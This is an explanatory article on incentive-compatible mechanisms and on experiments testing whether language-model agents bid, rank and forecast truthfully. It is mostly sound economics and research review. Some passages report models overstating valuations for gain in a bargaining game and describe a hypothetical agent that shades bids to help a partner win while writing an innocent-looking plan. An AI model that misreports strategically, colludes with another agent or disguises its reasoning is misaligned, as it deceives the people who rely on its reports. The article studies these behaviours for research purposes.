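# How language-model agents behave under incentive-compatible mechanisms

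## What incentive compatibility guarantees, and what it assumes about the agent

An incentive-compatible mechanism is a set of rules under which each participant does best by reporting its private information truthfully. Economists developed the idea for people and firms. School districts use such rules to assign pupils to schools, and in 2017 the US government used them to buy broadcasting rights back from television stations. Since about 2023 researchers have also tried them on language-model agents, which are AI systems that read a written description of a situation and answer with a bid, a ranking or a forecast. These mechanisms are appealing because, if an agent's interest leads it to report the truth, whoever hands out work or resources can rely on the reports without inspecting the agent.

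A *mechanism* is a set of rules that turns participants' reports into an allocation and sometimes payments. *Private information* is what a participant knows and the designer does not, such as how much a painting is worth to a bidder or which school a pupil prefers. A *report* is what the participant submits, such as a bid, a ranking, a probability or a claim about its own ability. A report is truthful when it matches the participant's actual value, preference order or belief.

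The result of one agent's report usually depends on what the others report. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li, 2024) therefore distinguishes two senses in which truthful reporting can be best. A mechanism is *strategy-proof* when truthful reporting is a *dominant strategy*, meaning that it is a best response whatever the other participants do. A mechanism is *Bayesian incentive compatible*, a weaker property, when truthful reporting is an equilibrium. In that case, truthful reporting is best on average for an agent that knows how the others' private information is distributed and expects them to report truthfully too.

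Making truth an equilibrium is a weaker guarantee than strategy-proofness, as an example shows. Three bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 49 dollars. Each reports a value, the highest report wins, and the winner pays two-thirds of its own report. If its rivals are truthful, a bidder with a value of 30 who reports r wins with probability (r/49)² and makes a profit of 30 − 2r/3 when it wins. Its expected profit, the product of the two, is largest at r = 30, so truth is an equilibrium. But suppose the bidder learns that neither rival will report more than 15. A report of 16 now wins at a price of 10.67, for a profit of 19.33, while the truth earns only 10. Strategy-proofness removes this dependence on beliefs about others. This also makes it convenient for experiments because, as Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) point out in *Engineering Simplicity*, the truthful benchmark then holds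 without any estimate of how opponents will play.

### The second-price auction

The standard example of a strategy-proof mechanism is the sealed-bid auction that William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Each bidder submits one bid in secret. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

Suppose a bidder values the item at v and the highest rival bid is m. The bidder earns v − m if it wins and nothing if it loses, so its own bid affects only whether it wins. It wants to win when m is below v and to lose when m is above v, and bidding v gives it the outcome it wants in either case.

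The proof compares a bid of v first with a lower bid b, then with a higher one. If m is below b, both v and b win and pay m. If m is above v, both lose. They differ only when m falls between b and v, where the truthful bid earns v − m and the lower bid earns nothing. Bidding below one's value, which economists call *shading*, can therefore only forfeit profitable wins. A bid higher than v also changes the result only when m falls between the two bids, and there it wins at a price above v, which is a loss. A rival bid of exactly v changes nothing, since winning at that price earns zero. No bid does better than v against any m.

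For a bidder with a value of 30, the profits look like this:

| Highest rival bid | Bid 25 | Bid 30 (truthful) | Bid 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | wins, pays 20: +10 | wins, pays 20: +10 | wins, pays 20: +10 |
| 28 | loses: 0 | wins, pays 28: +2 | wins, pays 28: +2 |
| 35 | loses: 0 | loses: 0 | wins, pays 35: −5 |

The result does not depend on the bidder's taste for risk. Li notes that truthful bidding maximises expected utility whatever the bidder's risk preferences.

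The table also shows why the lesson is hard to learn from experience. A bid of 40 does as well as the truthful bid in two of the three rows. The proof establishes that truthful bidding is best, but doesn't guarantee that it is best by much. Against two truthful rivals with values spread evenly from 0 to 49, our bidder earns about 3.75 on average by truthfully bidding 30. Bidding 40 reduces that average by 1.53, bidding 25 by 0.28, and bidding 29 by about 0.01.

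### Rankings and forecasts

Many allocation problems involve no money. *Deferred acceptance*, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described in 1962, matches applicants to schools using only the applicants' rankings and each school's order of priority. Every applicant first applies to their top choice. Each school provisionally holds its highest-priority applicants, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest. Rejected applicants then apply to the next school on their lists, where they may displace an applicant it was holding. When there are no more rejections, the provisional places become final.

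Suppose an applicant prefers North to South but has a better chance at South. Under the older "Boston" procedure, schools make final admissions in each round, so a failed application to North can lose her the place at South. Deferred acceptance removes that danger because South's places are still provisional when North rejects her, and she takes one if she outranks somebody South is holding. Putting South first would only give up her chance at North. Lester Dubins and David Freedman gave a full proof in 1981, which also rules out indirect effects, such as her application to North bumping another applicant who then competes with her at South. The guarantee covers only the side that applies. If hospitals apply to doctors, a doctor can sometimes gain by misreporting how she ranks the hospitals.

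For probabilities the corresponding device is a *proper scoring rule*: a payment for forecasts whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports its real belief. One version of the Brier score pays 1 − (r − y)², where r is the reported probability of an event and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who believes the probability is p expects

p[1 − (r − 1)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

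The report r appears only in the last term, a squared distance that is zero when r = p and positive otherwise, so the best report is the agent's belief p. If the belief is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.79, reporting 0.9 gives 0.75, and reporting 1 gives 0.70.

Squaring the error matters because under the simpler payment 1 − |r − y|, the same forecaster would expect to earn 0.58 by reporting its true belief and 0.70 by claiming certainty, so it would do better to exaggerate.

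### What the proofs take for granted

All three arguments assume an idealised agent that has the payoff specified in the model, understands the rules, chooses the report that maximises that payoff, and gains nothing outside the mechanism.

Each guarantee assumes that the agent cares only about a particular payoff. In the auction, that payoff is value minus price. A spiteful bidder with a value of 30, facing a rival who bids 35, can raise its own losing bid to 34 and make the rival pay 4 more. The bidder must also know its value. If all bidders have noisy estimates of one common value, winning is a sign that one's own estimate was too high, and the proof no longer applies. In deferred acceptance, the applicant must care only about where it ends up. An applicant who hates rejection has a reason to rank a safe school first. The Brier score requires a stronger assumption than the auction does,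 because the forecaster must care about the expected score and not about its spread. For a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7, a truthful report scores 0.91 if the event happens and 0.51 if it does not. A report of 0.5 scores 0.75 either way, so a cautious enough forecaster will report 0.5 instead.

To understand the rules, an agent must also believe them. A bidder that thinks a second-price auction is a first-price one, where winners pay their own bids, will bid less than the item is worth to it, which is sensible under the rules it has in mind. Participants have some grounds for distrust. Li recounts that the National Resident Matching Program, which assigns American medical graduates to hospitals, once told students that honest ranking was in their interest when it was not. Google made a similar false claim about its advertising auction.

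The agent then has to find the best report and bother to submit it. In the auction example, a bidder who finds arithmetic tedious might reasonably ignore the one-cent difference between 29 and 30.

The last assumption, that the mechanism is the entire strategic interaction, is the easiest to overlook. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017), which introduced a stricter notion of strategy-proofness, explains in a footnote that this rules out agents later sending each other money or throwing bricks through each other's windows. Side payments are enough to break the auction result. If three bidders have values of 30, 28 and 15 and the second stays out, the first pays 15 instead of 28, and the two can split the 13 saved. Repetition also causes problems, since a game with a dominant strategy typically has none once the same players repeat it. Similarly, a forecaster who profits when others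 believe an event is likely may accept a lower score in order to report a higher probability.

These failures are consistent with the theorems, because a mechanism's rules are incentive compatible only for a particular kind of agent. Somebody has to check separately whether a given agent is of that kind.

### Whether people report truthfully

Economists have started to require that mechanisms be *behaviourally incentive compatible*, meaning that the incentives lead actual participants, not only ideal ones, to report truthfully. (Some researchers, including Rees-Jones (2024) in *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis*, instead use the phrase for the assumption that people pursue incentives subject to modelled imperfections.) Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) proposed two minimal conditions. First, telling participants about the incentives should not push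 their reports further from the truth. Second, when participants choose among the incentives on offer, with no belief to report, most should choose the option that the theory identifies as best. A leading method for eliciting beliefs failed both conditions. In a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) call the second kind of check direct because it isolates the response to the incentives, whereas indirect tests look at behaviour inside the mechanism.

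An indirect test works only if the experimenter knows the bidder's true value. In an ordinary auction only the bidder knows it, so an observer cannot tell whether a bid of 25 is honest or shaded. Experimenters solve this problem with *induced values*, a method Smith (1976) set out in *Experimental economics*. The experimenter invents a prize with no worth of its own and promises each subject a particular sum for winning it. A subject with an induced value of 30 dollars who wins at a price of 20 takes home 10 dollars. Because the experimenter sets the value, they know the truthful bid in advance.

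The method assumes that an autonomous person offered a costless choice between more money and less will take more. Smith (1980) calls this assumption nonsatiation in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, a later statement of the method. He notes that it can fail if subjects find deciding laborious, enjoy the game for its own sake, or care about what the others earn. Experimenters therefore make rewards large relative to the effort and keep each subject's rewards private.

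Under these conditions people bid badly in sealed second-price auctions. In his 2017 experiment, Li had 18 groups of four subjects play ten rounds for cash. The gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value, which is the error in the final price, averaged $8.04 over the first five rounds and $4.99 over the last five. By comparison, a winner could expect to earn about $4 if everyone bid truthfully. Prices in the last five rounds were on average $4.22 too high, so the errors did not cancel out.

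*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses published statistics to reconstruct how people bid. It estimates that about 50% of Li's subjects played the dominant strategy and about 40% bid above their values. John Kagel and Dan Levin reported less truthful bidding in 1993, with 67% of bids above value, 27% at value and 6% below. Across the four human studies that Shah and colleagues use for sealed second-price auctions, the truthful share never exceeds about half, and overbidding is always more common than underbidding. People bid more truthfully when the same auction runs as a rising price clock, which makes it *obviously strategy-proof*. This means that wherever an agent could first deviate from truthful bidding, the worst result of staying truthful is at least as good as the best result of deviating.

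People also misreport their preferences outside auctions and laboratories. The American medical match uses a version of deferred acceptance in which doctors apply, and it advises them to rank jobs in their true order. According to Li, 17% of graduating students said in a survey that they had submitted an untruthful list, and 23% of recent participants did so in a paid experiment with the same procedure. Survey answers can mislead, but misranking is hard to doubt in certain degree-programme matches, where some students rank a programme without a scholarship above the identical programme with one. *The mechanism is truthful, why aren't you* (Hassidim, Marciano, Romm and colleagues, 2017) reviewed evidence from several countries and found that misranking was associated with lower cognitive ability and with expecting stronger competition, even though the strength of the competition gives an applicant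 no reason to misrank in a strategy-proof mechanism.

### Giving a language model a value

Researchers apply the induced-value method to language models by stating the value in the prompt. In a typical set-up, used by Shah and colleagues, the prompt gives the model a role ("Bidder Andy"), names the other bidders, explains the payment rule and states a private value, such as 26. It also states the goal: "Your top priority is to place a bid that maximizes your expected profit." The model writes a plan of up to 100 words, then a bid. A program compares the bid with those of two other copies of the same model, which have their own values, and determines the winner and the price. In the main experiments, each auction is independent and the model never receives the result.

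The prompt copies everything in Smith's procedure except the money. A human subject with an induced value of 26 dollars can earn cash. Nobody receives the profit in the simulated auction, so the experimenter relies on the model following the instruction to maximise profit rather than on nonsatiation. In 1980 Smith discussed the human equivalent, experiments that ask subjects to act as if their profits were real. He thought them useful and informative, but more likely than paid experiments to give results that vary with the experimenter, the subjects and the complexity of the task.

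That warning also applies to prompts, because rewording one may change the model's goal as well as its understanding of the rules. Induced values still fix the truthful report in advance, for models as well as for people. If a model with a value of 26 bids 20 in a second-price auction, its report is false. But we cannot tell from the bid alone whether the model misread the payment rule, miscalculated, or pursued something other than the profit specified in its instructions.

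## Truth, error, strategy and habit: four explanations of a report

If a language model values an item at 30 and bids 30 in a second-price auction, it may have worked out that bidding truthfully pays best. It may also have recognised the auction from a textbook, or it may state its value whenever asked. A bid of 25.50 is just as ambiguous. Four explanations cover most cases: truth, error, strategy and habit.

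An *instrumental truth* is a truthful report that the agent chooses because it expects it to increase its payoff. A *mistake* is a report by an agent that pursues its payoff but misreads the rules or miscalculates. A *strategic misreport* is a false report that the agent expects to serve its goal, which may differ from the goal in its instructions. A *non-instrumental report* follows a habit, a norm or a cue, and does not change when the incentives change.

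A model can report its true value for reasons other than maximizing its payoff. A model disposed to honesty may state its value under any payment rule, and one that has learned enough economics may answer "second-price auction" with "bid your value". When Shah and colleagues ran the auction as a rising price clock, the reasoning model GPT-5-mini stated the dominant strategy and never completed the price-by-price procedure. It may have worked out the strategy from the rules or remembered it.

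It can also be hard to tell a mistake from a habit. In sealed second-price auctions, Zhu and colleagues found that the models' most common plan was to bid just below value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only if winners pay their own bids. The low bid is a mistake if the model would drop this plan once it understood the payment rule, and a habit if it would keep bidding low anyway.

The explanation for a report matters because it predicts what the agent will do under other rules. If a design error makes lying advantageous, an agent that told the truth only for strategic reasons will start to lie, while one with an honest disposition will still tell the truth. A clearer description of the rules may correct a mistake, but it won't deter an agent that misreports on purpose.

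### One value, three auctions

To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to change the incentives while keeping the agent's private value fixed. If the value changed too, a different bid might reflect only that change.

Suppose again that three bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 49, and that our agent's value is 30. The agent bids in a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, then in a second-price auction, and then in a third-price auction, where the highest bidder pays the third-highest bid, which here is the lowest.

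In the first-price auction, a truthful bid earns nothing even when it wins, so a profit-maximiser must bid below its value. If its two rivals bid two-thirds of their values, a bid of b beats any rival with a value below 1.5b, and the chance of beating both is proportional to b². For a bidder with a value of 30, expected profit is therefore proportional to b²(30 − b), which is largest at b = 20.

In the third-price auction the equilibrium is to bid twice one's value. If an agent with a value of 30 only just beats a rival who bids 60, that rival also has a value of 30, so the remaining rival's value is between 0 and 30 and its bid is between 0 and 60. This lowest bid sets the price and averages 30, so the agent breaks even on average. It would make an average profit from beating a top rival who bid less than 60 and an average loss from beating one who bid more, so 60 is its best bid. With n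 bidders, the equilibrium bid is (n − 1)/n times the value in a first-price auction and (n − 1)/(n − 2) times the value in a third-price auction, and Shah and colleagues use these formulas as benchmarks.

Here is how different agents with a value of 30 would bid. The last agent wants a partner with a value of 28 to win, and the partner follows the equilibrium formulas.

| Agent | First-price | Second-price | Third-price |
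|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises its own profit | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| Always states its value | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Habitually shades by 15% | 25.50 | 25.50 | 25.50 |
| Mistakes every auction for a first-price one | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Wants its partner to win | below 18.67 | below 28 | below 56 |

The second-price auction alone cannot distinguish the profit-maximiser from the always-truthful agent, because both make the same bid. It also cannot show whether a bid of 25.50 came from the habitual shader or from the agent helping its partner. The other two auctions identify the profit-maximiser, because only its bid falls to 20 in one and rises to 60 in the other.

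The three auctions do not separate every explanation. The confused agent bids exactly like one that habitually shades by a third. The partner's helper could bid 10 in all three auctions and get what it wants every time, which would also look like a habit. The experimenter could test for this by replacing the partner with a stranger. The helper would then have no reason to bid low, but a habitual shader would still bid low. Changing the payment rule is enough only when the agent has the goal the experimenter specified.

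The figures of 20 and 60 also depend on how the agent expects its rivals to bid, since neither auction is strategy-proof. One solution is to use programmed rivals and tell the agent how they bid. GPT-5-mini bids close to the benchmark under both first- and second-price rules, but it could be recalling the standard formulas, which appear in textbooks. A harder test would use an unfamiliar rule. For example, if the winner pays half its own bid, the profit-maximising bid is 40.

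### Further tests

A first-price auction can serve as a control in which an agent can gain by lying, as can the Boston procedure for rankings and the payment 1 − |r − y| for forecasts. An agent that lies profitably in the control and tells the truth in the incentive-compatible version is probably responding to incentives. If it tells the truth in both, it may have an honest disposition, or it may not have noticed that it could gain by lying. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, found that a strategy-proof matching procedure did not always produce more truthful rankings than one that was not strategy-proof, so incentives alone are unlikely to explain the truthful rankings.

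Another approach is to keep the mechanism and vary the penalty for lying. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tests six models in a bargaining game where two agents divide 100 tokens in proportion to the valuations they state. Each agent's true valuation is private, and overstating it brings a larger share. The penalty for misstatement is 0, 80 or 250. At 80, lying breaks even for the most unequal pairs of valuations, and at 250 it always leaves the agent worse off. With the largest penalty, the five reasoning models almost stopped lying, while Llama 3.3 70B barely changed.

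Llama and Claude Opus 4.7 overstated their valuations at similar average rates across all conditions (9.5% and 11.9% of cases), but Claude's lying responded to the penalty about seven times as strongly. Zaman and colleagues think that Llama was not weighing the expected cost of lying. This is plausible, although their result is consistent with either a habit or a mistake. Stronger models can also be insensitive to payoffs. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) found that GPT-4o's choices in several cooperation games stayed fairly steady when the payoffs changed.

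However, models can respond to changed stakes even when the incentives are the same. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better in any one round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They multiplied every penalty by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000. This is like switching from dollars to cents, and should make no difference to an agent that only tries to minimize its penalties. Yet the gap between a model's highest and lowest cooperation rates ranged from 8 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 64 for Grok 4.20.

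A stakes test therefore needs a comparison condition in which the numbers change but the best report does not. The bargaining experiment lacked one, but large numbers alone probably don't explain its result. All five of its reasoning models lied less when lying became unprofitable, whereas the models in the rescaling experiment changed their behavior in different directions.

The experimenter can also ask the agent for its value when nothing depends on the answer. If the agent answers 30 after bidding 25.50, it has not lost track of its value, but the answer does not show why it bid less. This neutral question is more useful when the experimenter cannot assign the private information, as with a model's confidence in its own answer, because it then provides the only baseline. Models can answer the same question differently each time, so the neutral and incentivized versions both need many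 repetitions. An agent with a reason to hide its real belief may also hide it in the neutral version.

Rewording the rules without changing the payoffs tests for misunderstanding. If a clearer description moves the bid from 25.50 to 30, the low bid was probably a mistake. But the agent may instead be responding to a cue in the new wording, particularly a hint that honesty is safe, without understanding the rule. Wording does not always matter. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a game in which players could impose costly sanctions on one another. The experimenters changed only the sanction's name, using words such as "fee" and "punishment", and concluded that cooperation fell because of the sanction's cost, not its name.

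Finally, one can check whether the misreport raised the agent's profit. Against two truthful rivals, our habitual shader loses about 0.23 per auction on average by bidding 25.50 instead of 30, so it probably wasn't trying to raise its own profit. But the same misreport can raise its joint profit with a partner. Suppose the partner bids 28 and the third bidder bids less than 25.50. If the agent bids 30, it wins, pays 28 and earns 2. If it bids 25.50, it earns nothing, but the partner wins, pays 25.50 and earns 2.50, so the pair earns 0.50 more in total. A profitable misreport doesn't prove strategy either, since an agent that always shades by a third will bid optimally in this first-price auction by accident.

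### Why the agent's own explanation is not enough

Asking the model for its reasons would be simpler, but a model can announce its bid accurately without revealing what caused it. Zhu and colleagues collected written plans before each bid, and the plans predicted the bids. Where a plan named a sum, the bid matched it almost exactly, with correlations between 0.97 and 0.99.

In one experiment, the prompt explained that a bid determines whether the bidder wins, not what the bidder pays. The average error fell from $3.20 to $1.95, but a keyword search did not find this point in any of the 600 plans. Another prompt told the models to consider the worst case for each bid. The share of plans with worst-case language rose from 2% to 43%, but the bids did not detectably improve overall. Keyword searches miss paraphrases, so these results do not prove that the models' understanding stayed the same.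 They do mean that a better explanation is not evidence of a better decision, or the reverse. An agent helping a partner also has a reason to write a plan that looks innocent.

Researchers can intervene in a model's internal computation instead of relying on its words. In *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026), pushing internal activity along a direction associated with a game's incentives changed the choices of two Qwen models in games with dominant strategies. The change was larger than that from pushing along any of three permuted directions. There was no clear effect in Llama. The result suggests that payoffs written in a prompt can influence a model's choices, though the paper describes the direction as one way to change those choices, possibly among others, and not as the model's incentive mechanism.

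### Is a prompted payoff an incentive?

All these tests assume that the agent has a goal. Smith's human subjects already wanted money, but in most experiments with language models the goal comes from the prompt.

Legal writers disagree about whether AI agents can have incentives in the ordinary sense. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that performance pay cannot readily be applied to AI agents because they arguably lack the self-interest it relies on, and that building self-interest into them might make them harder to align. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that the law will need to give AI agents incentives directly, because training leaves them with goals that their users cannot fully predict or monitor. Agents need resources to pursue their goals, so the law can influence them by controlling those resources. But this argument requires an agent with stable goals and a lasting identity,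 and a simulated bidder that exists for one prompt has no later use for its winnings.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026) provide the most direct experimental comparison in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries, and used the choices to rank each model's preferences. These rankings predicted about 94% of each model's further choices. They then set writing and translation tasks as competitions and told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. Judges compared the entries without knowing which outcome the model had been promised.

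Models did not reliably write better for outcomes they ranked highly in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, as they should have if the preferences worked as incentives. Overall, entries written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of comparisons. Simply urging the models to perform well improved their work in 25 of the 28 combinations, so they could write better but did not do so for outcomes they had appeared to prefer. Essay quality differs from a report to a mechanism, however, because lying in a report may take no extra effort.

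Offers of money have done no better. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) promised 23 models $0.50 for each correct answer on eight tasks. Average accuracy was 68.6%, compared with 68.1% when the prompt stated that there was no payment. They suggest that models have no spare effort that payment could draw out, but this is hard to reconcile with the effect of exhortation on writing. A simpler explanation is that every prompt already told the model to be as accurate as possible, so the payment added no new goal.

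Experimental economists have mostly accepted hypothetical payment as a substitute for real payment. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) recommend stating a hypothetical payment scheme, as in experiments with people, although removing it made little difference to the consistency of their models' choices. They also suggest that models may lack a utility function of their own and so be less likely to report untruthfully. The bargaining game is evidence against this, because models overstated their valuations when doing so benefited them and mostly stopped when it didn't.

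Zaman and colleagues conclude from their wider set of tasks that stating an incentive in a prompt is not enough to change behaviour. Incentives that only restated an existing goal had little effect in four of their six environments. The bargaining penalty also existed only inside the game, but it worked, and unlike those incentives it changed which report scored best.

A model can also treat a stated reward as an instruction. In *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), GPT-OSS-20B solved the same maths problems under a prompt that praised either caution or confidence. It hedged in three or four of 24 runs when the prompt praised caution and in one of 24 when it praised confidence. These numbers are small, and the model may have taken the praise as a request for a certain style. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) describes a test with stakes that a model might value for its own purposes.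 The test links the tokens the model wins in a gamble to extra GPU cores for future tasks. Even a model that responded clearly to that offer could be acting out how an AI is supposed to feel about computing power.

The instruction to maximise profit does seem to explain much of the models' behaviour. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (2025) describes an earlier experiment by Kitadai and colleagues with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer and leave both with nothing. When the experimenters stated what participants would receive but dropped the instruction, the models behaved more like people, who often reject offers they consider unfair.

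The prompted model is in a similar position to a clerk who bids on behalf of an employer. The clerk keeps none of the profit, and her reasons for following instructions, such as her salary, lie outside the auction. As long as she follows them, the second-price proof applies to her employer's profit, and she should bid what the item is worth to the employer. Similarly, "maximise your profit" gives a model a goal, and the payment rule makes some reports better than others for reaching it. The rule is an incentive relative to that goal, but it gives the agent no reason to adopt or keep the goal. For example, if the clerk's brother is also bidding, the rules of a second-price auction don't stop her from letting him win.

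## Bids in sealed second-price auctions

Language models from 2024 and early 2025 mostly bid less than their values in sealed second-price auctions, although bidding their full value would earn them at least as much as any other bid. Several newer models bid their values almost to the cent. Most of the evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues and Shah and colleagues, two overlapping teams whose latest papers date from September 2026.

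### How far older models bid from their values

In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, three bidders compete for one item. A program randomly assigns each bidder a whole-dollar value from $0 to $49, and each bidder submits one bid in dollars and cents. The experiment tests Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B. The researchers picked models that could follow the rules but still made enough errors to study, so the results do not describe the best models of 2026.

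All four models bid too low on average. The shortfall was $0.50 for Claude, $1.60 for Gemini, $3.30 for GPT-4o and $5.30 for Gemma. Gemma's shortfall was more than a fifth of the average value, $24.50. Some individual bids differed from the bidder's value by $10 to $20.

Averages like these can hide errors that cancel out. Claude's bids missed its values by about $2 on average, but some were too high and others too low, which left a mean shortfall of only $0.50. Shah and colleagues therefore use a measure that ignores direction, the scaled mean absolute deviation:

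scaled deviation = 100 × (average distance between bid and benchmark) ÷ (average benchmark bid).

The benchmark is the optimal bid in theory, which in a second-price auction is the bidder's value. Suppose three bidders with values of 10, 20 and 30 bid 9, 22 and 27. Their bids differ from the benchmark by 2 on average. Dividing this by the average benchmark bid of 20 gives a scaled deviation of 10%. The scaling lets us compare auctions whose benchmark bids differ in size. With three bidders, for example, the benchmark in a first-price auction is a third lower than in a second-price one.

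Shah and colleagues report these results for second-price auctions with independent values:

| Bidder | Scaled deviation | Bids at or near value | Share of the other bids that were too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.7% | 27% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.0% | 74% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 8.7% | 31% | 81% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.7% | 27% | 33% |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.9% | 4% | 94% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.2% | 99% | 100% (a single bid) |

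For the models, "near" means within 2% of value. The human figures are reconstructed from statistics that Kagel and Levin published in 1993, so small differences between people and models mean little. The direction of the errors differs much more clearly. People who miss their value nearly always bid too much, whereas GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama nearly always bid too little. Only Claude's errors tend to be overbids, as people's are.

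Similar scaled deviations can come from opposite behaviour. Shah and colleagues also ran second-price auctions in which the bidders' values had a common component, so a bidder with a high value was likely to face rivals with high values. Truthful bidding is still the dominant strategy in these auctions. People deviated from it by 9.3% and GPT-4o by 10.7%, but 80% of the people's inaccurate bids were too high, while 92% of GPT-4o's were too low. A seller would therefore earn more than the theory predicts from the people and less from GPT-4o.

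The size of the models' errors is less certain than their direction. GPT-4o deviated by 8.7% in the main experiment, but by 11.8% in other runs with the standard description of the auction. It deviated by 14.8% when the researchers made its output less random than usual and by 12.9% when they made it more random. Zhu and colleagues found an average shortfall of $3.30, which implies a deviation of at least 13%. But in all three randomness settings, 81% to 88% of GPT-4o's inaccurate bids were too low. The direction of Claude's errors is less stable. It bid about $0.50 too little on average in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, and about $0.50 too much in one set of auctions by Shah and colleagues.

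### The same discount under three payment rules

An agent that pursues profit should change its bid when the payment rule changes. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o bid under first-, second- and third-price rules and collected about 11,000 of the short plans it wrote before bidding. The first two rows below come from their data. The other two give the equilibrium for three bidders and the average profit a bidder with a value of 30 would lose by bidding as GPT-4o did instead of optimally when its rivals play the equilibrium.

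| | First-price | Second-price | Third-price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans that announce a bid below value | 66% | 68% | 60% |
| GPT-4o's bid as a share of its value | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Equilibrium bid as a share of value | 0.67 | 1 | 2 |
| Average loss with a value of 30 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 2.21 |

With a value of 30, these shares correspond to bids of 24.60, 26.40 and 26.40. A profit-maximiser would bid 20, 30 and 60. GPT-4o behaves much more like an agent that bids about 15% below its value in every auction. It doesn't behave as though it had mistaken every auction for a first-price one, because it would then have bid about 20 each time.

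A different guess about how the rivals bid can't justify these bids either. If the two rivals also bid 82% of their values in the first-price auction and 88% in the third-price auction, a bidder with a value of 30 still does best by bidding 20 in the first-price auction and 60 in the third-price auction.

GPT-4o bid about 7% more under the second-price rule than under the first-price rule, whereas the optimal bid is 50% higher. The figures combine many versions of the prompt, some of which explain the payment rule, so the small increase may not reflect the change of rule.

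A fixed discount would also explain why GPT-4o appears to make opposite errors in different auctions. If an agent values an item at 30 and bids 25, the bid is too high in a first-price auction but too low in a second-price auction. Shah and colleagues found that 86% of GPT-4o's inaccurate bids in first-price auctions were too high, compared with 19% in second-price auctions, and Gemini shows the same reversal.

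Zhu and colleagues tested the other three models in fewer auctions. Gemini bid between 0.88 and 0.93 of its value under all three rules. Gemma bid 0.85 of its value under the first-price rule and only 0.75 under the third-price rule, where it should have bid far more. Claude's bids went from 0.98 to 1.07 of its value, and its plans were less consistent. None of the models bid close to twice its value in the third-price auction.

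The habit costs more than two dollars in a third-price auction but so little in a second-price auction that it would be hard to notice from profits alone (last row of the table).

### What the models planned to do

The models most often tried to keep a profit margin. For example, GPT-4o, with a value of $34, wrote in its plan "Bid just below my value to maximize my profit if I win" and bid $33.90. Bidding ten cents below its value doesn't increase the profit from winning, because the winner pays the second-highest bid.

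Other plans contained different reasons for a wrong bid. GPT-4o once guessed that its rivals would bid between $25 and $30, so it bid $31 on an item worth $33 to it. When an item was worth $14 to it, it bid $14.50 to improve its chances of winning. Gemini bid $8.50 on an item worth $17 to it because "a good starting point is half my value".

Zhu and colleagues counted such plans by searching for characteristic words and phrases. In the basic version of the auction, with 150 plans from each model, 88% of Gemini's plans, 61% of GPT-4o's and 54% of Claude's called for a bid below value. Another 25% of Claude's plans called for a bid above value, which helps to explain why its errors largely cancel. Gemma's plans rarely tied the bid to its value, but 89% of them expressed concern about overpaying and 73% speculated about rivals.

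Very few plans contained the argument for truthful bidding. Claude correctly restated who pays what in 11% of its plans and GPT-4o in 9%, while Gemini and Gemma never did. Only one of the 600 plans, by Gemini, used the language of dominant strategies. However, a model may understand a rule without repeating it in a plan of about 70 words. The keyword counts are also rough, and a separate language model that sorted a sample of plans into broad types agreed with the keyword method on only 64% of them.

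The bids followed the plans closely. When a plan named an amount, the bid differed from it by an average of $0.28 to $0.82, depending on the model. Across all versions of the second-price prompt, 97% of plans to bid below value led to a bid below value, by an average of $1.84. Plans to bid above value led to a bid above value 88% of the time. Most of the error was therefore already in the plans, and mistakes in turning them into bids added little.

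Deliberate shading explains only part of the underbidding. Of the 14,073 plans, 4,541 included no stated intention to bid at, above or below value, and the resulting bids averaged $4.84 below value. Their total shortfall was larger than that of the 7,469 bids that followed a plan to shade. Gemma produced more than half of the bids without a stated intention, usually while describing itself as cautious or conservative. Its average shortfall of $5.30 seems to come mostly from general caution about paying too much, whereas Gemini's smaller shortfall is consistent with a habit of leaving a profit margin.

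These data suggest that GPT-4o bids low mainly out of habit, because its bids barely change with the payment rule. The low bids could still reflect a mistake, since explaining the payment rule moves some models' bids closer to their values.

### Newer models bid their values

Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the standard description of the auction, these models' bids differed from their values by an average of about $0.03, or roughly a tenth of a percent of the average value, compared with $3.20 for the four older models.

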